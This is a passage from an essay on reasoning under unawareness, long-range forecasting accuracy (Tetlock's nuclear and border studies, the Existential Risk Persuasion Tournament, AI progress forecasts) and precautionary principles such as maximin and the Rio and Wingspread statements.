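An example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, which Steele and Stefánsson also use, shows the problem. Suppose you know that a ten-pence coin is fair, and you believe that every such coin has a lion on its tails side. You give "heads" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that a few of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead, and you give "Stonehenge" a probability of 0.1. If you keep heads and lion in their old ratio, each drops to 0.45. But a fair coin is no less likely to land heads because its tails side might have a different design. Heads should stay at 0.5, and lion should drop to 0.4.

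Defenders of the rule could say that in such cases we first notice the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the man learns nothing further between hearing about the party and doubting the affair. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates revising what we are aware of from extending our beliefs to cover it. He argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need an account of the first step before we can state any rule for the second. With the coin, this would presumably mean working out that Stonehenge is one of the ways to land tails before giving it a probability. That order is sensible, but the result then depends mostly on the judgment about where the new possibility belongs.

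Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original theory to cases in which a discovery rules out something people had thought possible. Steele and Stefánsson go further and doubt that any general rule can determine which beliefs a discovery should leave unchanged. They can only describe when the old ratios should stay the same, which is roughly when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison in question.

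In many of these examples, someone overlooks a possibility that other people know about. Steele and Stefánsson count this as limited awareness because overlooking a possibility affects a decision in the same way whether or not anyone else has thought of it. Their example of a wholly new idea is Einstein's special theory of relativity. Before Einstein, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Once they learned of his theory and accepted it, they changed their minds about how likely each answer was.

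This suggests that the most important discoveries are the most likely to change our other estimates. Someone in 1900 might have compared the chance that an epidemic would kill a million people with the chance that an asteroid would. The idea that people could design a virus would have raised the first chance without changing the second, so the ratio between them would have changed. The more discoveries of this kind the distant future depends on, the less we can learn about it from today's ratios.

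### Knowing that our list is incomplete

People can allow for surprises before they happen if they suspect that their list of possibilities has gaps. Economists call this suspicion awareness of unawareness. Steele and Stefánsson think that we can learn from experience when to suspect gaps, because new and complicated situations have surprised people before. In the late 1960s, for example, scientists sent information between computers the size of small houses. Few people could foresee that this would lead to computers that fit in a pocket and give access to most of human knowledge. Anyone who introduces a radical new technology should therefore expect to have missed something.

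They also propose a test of consistency. Suppose you are planning a trip to the beach and give sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4 and "some other weather" 0.2. You expect someone to remind you soon what the other weather could be. If you expect to lower your probability of sunshine to 0.3 after that, you should lower it now. Otherwise a bookmaker could sell you a £1 bet on sunshine for 40p and buy it back for 30p after the reminder, and you would lose 10p whatever the weather. If you think you are equally likely to end up at 0.3 or 0.5, your present probability should be the average, 0.4.

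The test shows whether a person's expectations are consistent, but it does not supply them. It also applies only if the person's awareness grows and nothing else about how they judge changes. Steele and Stefánsson say that hallucinogenic drugs might change a person's values, and that planetary-scale geoengineering might change those of the whole human community. Someone who expects such a change has no duty to adopt the later opinion in advance. Our descendants might be better informed than we are but also have different values, in which case the test would not require us to defer to them.

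Solar geoengineering is Steele and Stefánsson's main example of a decision made with awareness of unawareness. It would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do something similar, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and even its supporters say most of its side effects are unknown. A policymaker could list the foreseeable outcomes, add a catch-all for the rest, and give each entry a probability and a value. She could then multiply each probability by its value and add the results to get the expected value.

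Suppose the foreseeable outcomes have a total probability of 0.9, and across them geoengineering would be better than doing without it by an average of 10 units of value. They contribute +9. The catch-all has a probability of 0.1. If the surprises in it would make geoengineering worse by an average of 50 units, the catch-all contributes −5, and the policymaker should go ahead. If they would make it worse by 150, the catch-all contributes −15, and she should not. The break-even point is 90 units worse. Her probability of a surprise is 0.1 in every case, so she can't use it to choose among these figures.

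We could infer her expectations from her decision. If she thinks geoengineering would be better in every case she can foresee but still votes against it, and her choices are consistent, she must expect the surprises to be bad. This inference doesn't give any reason for her pessimism.

There is some dispute about where such a reason could come from. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can evaluate experiences they have never had, except for the value of discovering what those experiences are like. Karni and Vierø (2016) assign a value to consequences that are unimaginable and may not even exist. As Steele and Stefánsson read them, that value measures how much a person likes surprises in general. This might be enough for someone deciding whether to go to a film festival, who may look forward to discovering a new kind of film. It seems a poor guide for someone making climate policy,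 because her liking for surprises doesn't affect the climate.

Steele and Stefánsson think the policymaker can do better by looking at the record. If the unforeseen results of major new technologies have mostly been harmful disruptions, she can expect the contents of this catch-all to be harmful too. This is the right kind of evidence, but the record is hard to interpret. Factories and steam engines led to climate change, which early industrialists had not considered, and linking computers together led to the internet. To find an average, she would have to decide which surprises count as similar to geoengineering and how to compare the harms with the benefits. She also has to include a catch-all for doing without geoengineering, because a warming planet may bring surprises too. We can therefore have fairly good grounds for expecting a surprise but very weak grounds for thinking it will be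 bad.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

A beginner playing chess against Deep Blue can predict the result but not the computer's moves, which is an example of Vingean uncertainty. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI safety and mathematics, we become less confident about an opponent's exact actions as it becomes more capable, but more confident about where they will lead.

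Arbital's entry uses a thought experiment to show that this involves more than ordinary uncertainty about the moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a novice, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the novice's probabilities. The novice has the same expectations about each machine's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

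When Deep Blue makes a move that the novice thought unlikely, the novice should suspect that the move is good and that the game will go worse than expected, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. An ideal reasoner could work out the likely result by tracing every line of play. People cannot do this, so they have to rely on knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win.

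This reasoning works even when we don't know all the options. If a skilled locksmith badly wants to get into a room, we can expect her to get in, although she may use a technique we have never heard of. Methods we haven't thought of only make her more likely to succeed. We don't need to list the ways to open a door to predict that she will end up in the room. We do need to understand the result correctly, just as the novice has to know what winning is.

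We also need to know the agent's aim. Suppose a chess champion wins 99 per cent of games against novices when trying to win, and 1 per cent when trying to lose, perhaps to encourage a child. A novice who thinks these aims equally likely should put the champion's chance of winning at (0.5 × 0.99) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.5. The novice can't predict who will win, despite knowing how strong the champion is. A more skilled champion would be no easier to predict, because greater skill makes the champion better at losing as well as at winning. Even when we know both players' aims, we can't predict the winner of a game between two champions, because the prediction depends on one side being much stronger.

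Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had built it to win. In other cases, we might infer an agent's aim from what it has done before. If its actions keep leading to the same result by different routes, it probably wants that result, and we can expect its future actions to lead there too. This prediction assumes that the agent's aims will not change.

Arbital's entry argues that we could learn something about an agent without knowing its goals. If we found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently from one part to another, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. Agents with very different goals tend to need the same means, such as energy, a pattern called instrumental convergence. We might therefore be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals.

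That would extend our knowledge considerably, because the limits of physics apply to any agent that needs energy. But we could draw the conclusion only if we recognised the machine as something built for a purpose, and knowing that it uses electricity would not tell us whether that purpose was good or bad for us, since it might run a hospital or a weapon. To predict who will win, we therefore have to identify an aim, whereas to predict energy use we need only assume that there is one.

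### How far these methods reach

In 1904, Icelanders built their country's first hydropower plant, though some people thought importing coal was a workable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson use the decision as an example of limited awareness, because the planners did not consider how burning coal affects the climate. Scientists had discovered the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but its danger was not widely known until the 1970s. Hydropower now provides about 55 per cent of the energy Iceland uses and coal about 2 per cent, and the choice looks right because of the climate effects the planners overlooked.

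If the planners had known all the methods described above, they could have predicted that Icelanders would go on wanting heat and light, and that engineers would find new ways to provide them, without being able to describe a solar panel. They could have suspected that coal and dams each had effects they hadn't thought of. They could also have kept many of their old comparisons, such as which of two rivers was more likely to flood, whatever else they found out. But they could not have known that the important surprise would concern the air, or that it would count against coal, so an entry for "unknown effects" beside each option would have given them no reason to choose the dam.

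The planners could at least have understood the missing reason if somebody had explained it, because lost harvests and flooded towns were bad in 1904 too. We may not have even that much in common with a future shaped by post-human minds. We can expect surprises, and if such minds have aims at all, we can expect them to use energy and to be good at getting what they want. But we can't say what they will bring about without knowing what they want, or whether it would be good or bad without also having a standard that applies to it, and no way of adding entries to a list can provide that knowledge or that standard.

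All these methods assume that something will stay the same, such as the forest the naturalist samples, the chess player's aim or the kind of event a catch-all covers. People have been making forecasts with dates attached for long enough that we can check how quickly such assumptions fail.

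## How far ahead have forecasts been accurate?

Most old forecasts about the distant future are hard to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?* found that many were too imprecise to mark right or wrong. Others are precise but concern figures that people may no longer be collecting reliably when the date arrives. One that we can check is from 1980, when forecasters expected the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.15 billion, so they were about 3 per cent too high. It helped that population changes slowly, and that more than half of the people alive in 2000 had already been born. But one accurate forecast doesn't show how far ahead people can usually forecast well, because other forecasts may have been less accurate. To measure that, researchers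 need many forecasts of the same kind, each with a probability attached.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that those she calls 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

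Suppose five of the next ten days are cloudy and five are clear, and it rains on three of the cloudy days.

| Forecast of rain | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 every day | (3 × 1² + 7 × 0²) / 10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 every day | (10 × 0.5²) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 every day | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 on cloudy days, 0 on clear days | (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 | 0.12 |

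If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who looks at the clouds scores much better.

A low score doesn't prove skill when the event is rare. If it rained on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who always gave rain a probability of 0 would score 0.01 without knowing anything about the weather. So we have to compare forecasters with simple rules such as "nothing will change" or "the usual share of these events will happen".

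### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to make forecasts for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Fifteen participants were specialists in nuclear weapons, nine were specialists in border disputes, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

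Tetlock wanted questions that were neither impossible, like naming the American president 25 years ahead, nor trivial, like whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. He asked about nuclear status and borders, which change slowly but do sometimes change. India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, so the answer to 12 per cent of the nuclear questions was yes within 25 years, compared with 23 per cent of the border questions.

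Tetlock and his colleagues compared the forecasters with two rules. One always predicted no change. The other always gave the true share of changes for each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| True share of changes | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
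| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| True share of changes | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 0.72 to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 0.09 to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 0.52 and 0.13. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this may be because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than how borders change.

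Errors grew with time on both topics, partly because more things change in 25 years than in 5, which makes even the rule that uses the true share of changes score worse. Comparing the forecasts with that rule better shows how foresight declined. The nuclear specialists' error was about a third as large as the rule's at 10 years and half as large at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two-thirds as large as the rule's at 5 and 10 years but nearly nine-tenths as large at 25, when knowing about particular borders added little to knowing how often borders change.

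Tetlock and his colleagues also fitted curves to these scores and extended them. They projected that forecasts about borders would worsen to 0.25, the score for always giving a probability of 50%, shortly after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that score after 100 years. This is weak evidence of foresight over a century, because the curves are fitted to three time horizons and 0.25 is easy to beat when changes are rare. Even always predicting no change beat it at 25 years.

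The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. The groups were small, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 0.1, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The period was also fairly calm, and Tetlock had picked topics on which forecasters had some chance of success.

### What a war would have done to the scores

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5 per cent within 10 years and 11 per cent within 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war in the first ten years would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

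Twenty-five years without a nuclear war are also weak evidence of how likely one was. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 25 years would still have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28 per cent. The researchers accept that we cannot know whether the annual risk was that high or a billion times smaller.

The specialists put the probability of nuclear war in the next 100 years at 40 per cent, and the other forecasters put it at 42 per cent. The specialists' figure fits their short-range forecast, because a risk of 5 per cent per decade adds up to about 40 per cent over ten decades. The other forecasters' 13 per cent per decade would add up to about 75 per cent, so they must either have expected the danger to fall or have underestimated how quickly risks accumulate. The specialists reasoned more consistently, but their better record gives us no reason to revise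 the 100-year estimate, because both groups gave nearly the same number.

The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of very small probabilities. If a war happens, someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 0.98 and someone who gave it 0.1 per cent scores 0.998, although the second person thought it ten times less likely. Tetlock and his colleagues recommend a logarithmic score instead, under which these two people would score about 4.6 and 6.9. This penalises complacency more heavily, but only after an event has happened.

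### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters usually improve by finding out quickly whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that this is impossible for threats to humanity's survival, because feedback is slow and near-term events that can stand in for the distant ones are hard to find. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, tried a tournament that also rewarded people for persuading one another.

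It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and the others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century, and exchanged arguments in several stages.

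According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of human extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. (The institute's later surveys define a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.) The two groups disagreed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war. People who thought one danger likely tended to think the others likely too, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the evidence on each danger.

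Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The way the tournament worked may partly explain this, as participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained of hasty notes and slow replies. The groups also differed from the start. About 42 per cent of the specialists had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such dangers very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

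Better discussions might have brought the groups closer, but two other findings suggest a shortage of evidence. The people most and least worried about artificial intelligence largely agreed on 45 questions about the next few years but drew different conclusions about the century, so the events of those years may not settle who is right.

The other finding comes from a survey of the public. When the institute asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("one in so many") instead of as a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most had thought about these questions before or were used to working with probabilities. Even so, an answer that depends so heavily on the question's wording contains very little information about extinction.

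### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

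The largest surprises came from technology, where forecasters underestimated some advances and overestimated others. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

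The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's older study forecast more accurately over 25 years than a rule that assumed no change, while most people in the tournament could not beat that rule over two or three years. The subject of a forecast can therefore matter more than how far ahead it is. Popper's argument that we cannot predict what people will discover may explain part of the difference, because test scores and hydrogen prices depend more directly on new discoveries than whether a country wants a bomb.

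The institute hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. This has not worked so far, because the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about the fate of humanity as the least accurate ones, and the correlations were all close to zero.

A series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since produced more forecasts of technical progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. A system reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. This meant solving only five of the 15 problems, but the experts had expected it to take five years.

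In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians as 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, a new system reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by various groups and found similar underestimates. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

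Correcting for such errors by assuming that progress will always be faster than forecasters think would have improved the forecasts about AI but made those about hydrogen worse. Nor would it be enough to forecast a catastrophe, which depends on what people do with the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. At most one of these conditions can come true, so nobody will be able to score both forecasts.

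### Is the future partly predictable, or have we reached the edge of the evidence?

Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. Sceptics hold that small disturbances grow so much that any apparent long-range skill is luck, while "meliorists" think that some things stay predictable for decades and others don't. The nuclear forecasts support the meliorists. Specialists gave the countries that later tested weapons eight times the average probability they gave the others, which we would not expect if our evidence had no bearing on events 25 years ahead. Sceptics can reply that this was one topic in one quiet period. The meliorists answer that giving the record no weight would itself be a bold forecast, since it would require certainty that the past was no longer any guide.

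The sceptics have a better case on extinction. According to *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, the tournament's long-range answers are more like opinion polls than forecasts. They show what thoughtful people believe, but there is no series of similar cases to check their calibration against. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. The specialists' 6 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent are therefore better treated as part of a range than as competing measurements.

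This does not make the uncertainty radical, because both groups understood what extinction meant and could argue about its causes. It is closer to Knightian uncertainty. Better forecasters might narrow the range. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, though both horizons are under a year.

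Forecasting records also leave out events that nobody asked about. Tetlock's 1988 list of possible nuclear powers did not include Ukraine or Kazakhstan, because both were part of the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its nuclear warheads were on their territory, and Tetlock added both countries to the list in 1997. Someone could have answered every question in 1988 correctly without foreseeing any of this. A catch-all question about countries not on the list could have shown that forecasters expected a surprise, but not that they foresaw a nuclear power breaking up.

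## If the uncertainty can be reasoned about, how much concern does a possible catastrophe deserve?

The 2022 tournament gives a range of probabilities for human extinction by 2100, roughly 1 to 6 per cent. How much concern the danger deserves, and how much to spend on preventing it, depends partly on how we use that range.

Suppose a community can give up 10 units to protect itself completely against a possible loss of 1,000 units. The units could be money, lives or anything else that people can add up. Without protection, the probability of the loss is between 0.001 and 0.1, and nobody has good grounds for narrowing that range.

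### Four rules for one decision

If the probability of the loss is *p*, protection saves 1,000*p* on average and costs 10, so its net benefit is 1,000*p* − 10. This is −9 at the bottom of the range, zero when *p* is 0.01, and +90 at the top.

| Rule | Without protection | With protection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a single probability | −1,000*p* | −10 | Protect if *p* is above 0.01 |
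| Agreement across the whole range | −1 to −100 | −10 | None |
| Best of the worst expected values | −100 | −10 | Protect |
| Best of the worst outcomes (maximin) | −1,000 | −10 | Protect |

People who favour expected value point out that it gives the best average result over many decisions, and that someone who sticks to one set of probabilities cannot be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But expected value requires a single probability, and the range from 0.001 to 0.1 has more than one midpoint. The ordinary midpoint is 0.0505, which gives protection a net benefit of 40.5. If we measure the range in multiples, the midpoint is 0.01, which is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top, and protection exactly breaks even. Some people use the principle of insufficient reason, treating possibilities as equally likely when they have no information about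 their probabilities. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this essentially arbitrary, because we have no reason to think the possibilities are equally likely either.

Under the second rule, the community should choose an option only if every probability in the range supports it. This avoids claiming more knowledge than the evidence provides, and it sometimes gives an answer. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Officials should adopt it, even though they know nothing about where in that range the benefits will fall. But the community's cost of 10 lies between the possible savings of 1 and 100, so some probabilities in the range support buying protection and others don't. The economist Truman Bewley suggested that people in this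 position stick with what they are already doing. A community that already had protection would keep it, while one with the same evidence but no protection would not buy any.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the third rule in 1989. It explains why most of Ellsberg's subjects preferred the urn with the known ratio, where the lowest probability of winning is higher. Its weakness is that only the top of the range affects how bad the danger looks. If the range ran from one in a billion to 0.1, the community would still pay up to 100 for protection. Under maximin it would pay up to 999, even if it knew the chance of the loss was one in a billion.

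In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Lara Buchak (2019) argues that people can reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, even when they know the probability exactly. This lets them be cautious without looking only at the worst case. Someone with only one life to live might choose a nearly certain career in law over a small chance of success in music, even if music has a slightly higher expected value. In one version of her theory, a person squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. A loss with a probability of 0.01 then gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, nearly twice its probability. Under this rule, our community would buy protection if *p* were above about 0.005, but not if it were 0.001.

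People can usually decide for themselves how cautious to be, but climate policy affects future people whom nobody can ask. Buchak argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should presume that they give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this attitude is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. One advantage is that worry about a catastrophe would not disappear once scientists had measured its probability. But the attitude does not supply the missing probability, and the community would still have to decide what to do with a range that includes 0.005.

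### Precautionary principles

Governments have often waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent it, as they did with asbestos. The precautionary principle is a family of rules meant to prevent such delays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, calls for measures even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. It also requires anyone proposing an activity to show that it is safe.

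The Rio version is compatible with every rule in the table because it rules out only one excuse for doing nothing. Stronger versions have to specify when precautions are worth taking. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to do this in 2006 by restricting maximin to suitable cases. In his example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If we have no idea how likely the outcomes are, the second option seems clearly better.

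Elsewhere maximin can be absurd. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if we are 99 per cent sure that the second would yield 15. Gardiner therefore borrowed three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

1. People cannot know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust them.
2. They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
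3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well. A family with a house worth 1,000 may not miss the premium of 10, but could not bear to lose the house. Our community meets the conditions if the loss would ruin it and it has little use for the 10, but not if the 10 would have paid for its only hospital, because it would be giving up something it cares about.

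Sunstein accepts that maximin is rational when people have much to lose and nothing of real value to gain, but he doubts that regulators are often in that position. Eliminating the worst case may be very expensive, create dangers of its own, or mean giving up enormous benefits, which he calls potential "miracles". He applies this to artificial intelligence, where both the harms and the benefits might be vast and we may be unable to assign probabilities to either. *Maximin*, an essay in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, adds that when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating them.

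Precautionary rules can also conflict with one another. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, but the chemical would harm animals that drank the water. He assigned a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

| | The treatment would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
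|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin we should do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of treating the lake is −17. We could instead minimise regret, the difference between what we get and the best we could have got in the same circumstances. Adding iron acetate could leave us at most 5 worse off than doing nothing, while doing nothing could leave us 7 worse off than adding it, so under this rule we should treat the lake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hansson sided with maximin and the economists Chisholm and Clarke with minimising regret. Their disagreement supports the view in *There is no core to precaution* that looking for one rule to capture every kind of caution makes little sense.

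### When precautions carry risks

The best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that they forbid everything. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that regulating a danger, ignoring it, and every course in between may each create risks to health or the environment. A rule against any step that might cause harm would therefore forbid both acting and doing nothing. He thought the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, tend to assume that nature is benign, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, while ignoring others, such as heat waves.

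A small change to our example shows how serious this problem is for maximin. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that protection itself will cause the loss of 1,000. The worst outcome with protection is now −1,010, including the cost of protection, while the worst outcome without it is still −1,000. Under maximin, the community should therefore refuse protection, even though the danger it removes is at least a million times more likely than the danger it creates. A rule that compares expected values avoids this problem, because the side effect adds only a millionth of a unit to the expected loss. But to use such a rule, the community needs some idea of how likely the side effect is. If it could not tell whether protection would do more good than harm overall, it would face what philosophers call cluelessness.

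In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the British philosopher Rupert Read rejects the charge of paralysis. He argues that someone who stays at home forever to avoid traffic is not being careful, because lack of exercise is dangerous too, so we have to consider what is cautious on balance. This is sensible, but Read thereby concedes much of what Sunstein wants, because judging what is cautious on balance requires comparing risks. He accepts that we can partly calculate such risks, but thinks we should make most decisions by experience, rules of thumb and ethical values.

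Read also argues that we should act more strongly against a danger we can't calculate than against one we can. If climate models are unreliable, he says, the climate may turn out worse than they predict as well as better, so people who distrust the models should be more cautious. Whether this follows depends on how harm grows with warming. Suppose harm grows with the square of the warming, so that three degrees would do 9 units of harm. If one degree and five degrees are equally likely, the average warming is still three degrees, but the expected harm is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13. If harm instead grew steadily, by 3 units per degree, the expected harm would stay at 9. Read's argument therefore works for dangers whose harm rises steeply and whose best case offers little to gain, which is how he describes climate change. It would not work for a technology that might bring either enormous harm or enormous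 benefit.

In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Read restricts the precautionary principle to cases where we risk ruin and have a workable alternative. He thinks the principle is no help if every option carries a risk of ruin. Hans Jonas recommended giving pessimistic forecasts more weight in general. Dupuy rejects the principle altogether because he thinks people fail to act on catastrophes they already know about.

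Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on it, and only the third departs from it. For irreversible harms, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, suggests paying to keep options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later. A community might pay a little now so that it can prevent the loss later if the loss proves likely.

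### When is a threat a real possibility?

Each of these principles needs some way of excluding far-fetched dangers. Anything we do might conceivably lead to disaster, and we can't take precautions against everything. Risk regulators call a danger *de minimis* if it is too small to bother with, such as a one in 19 billion lifetime chance of getting cancer from a food additive.

Gardiner's conditions seem to conflict here. If people know nothing about the probabilities, they can't tell which outcomes are realistic. The best answer is that the probabilities are unclear rather than absent. Scientists cannot predict when the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse, but they understand how melting could make it unstable and estimate that its collapse would eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres. That makes collapse a real possibility. People who fear that 5G masts will damage their health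 have no comparable evidence. A known mechanism, a similar event in the past, independent lines of evidence and agreement among experts all help to make a threat credible, and we could in principle express each of these as a rough probability. The size of a possible harm can justify acting on weaker evidence than usual, but only if there is some evidence that the harm could happen.

In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, the philosophers Carter and Peterson ask whether the amount of evidence we need before taking precautions should depend on what is at stake. If the standard is the same whatever the stakes, we need equally good evidence before restricting a nuclear reactor that might kill ten people and one that might kill ten billion, which seems wrong. If the standard depends on the stakes, we need to know who decides how serious the harm is. An environmental agency may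 regard the extinction of an Alaskan species of salmon as a disaster, while a construction company may care little about it.

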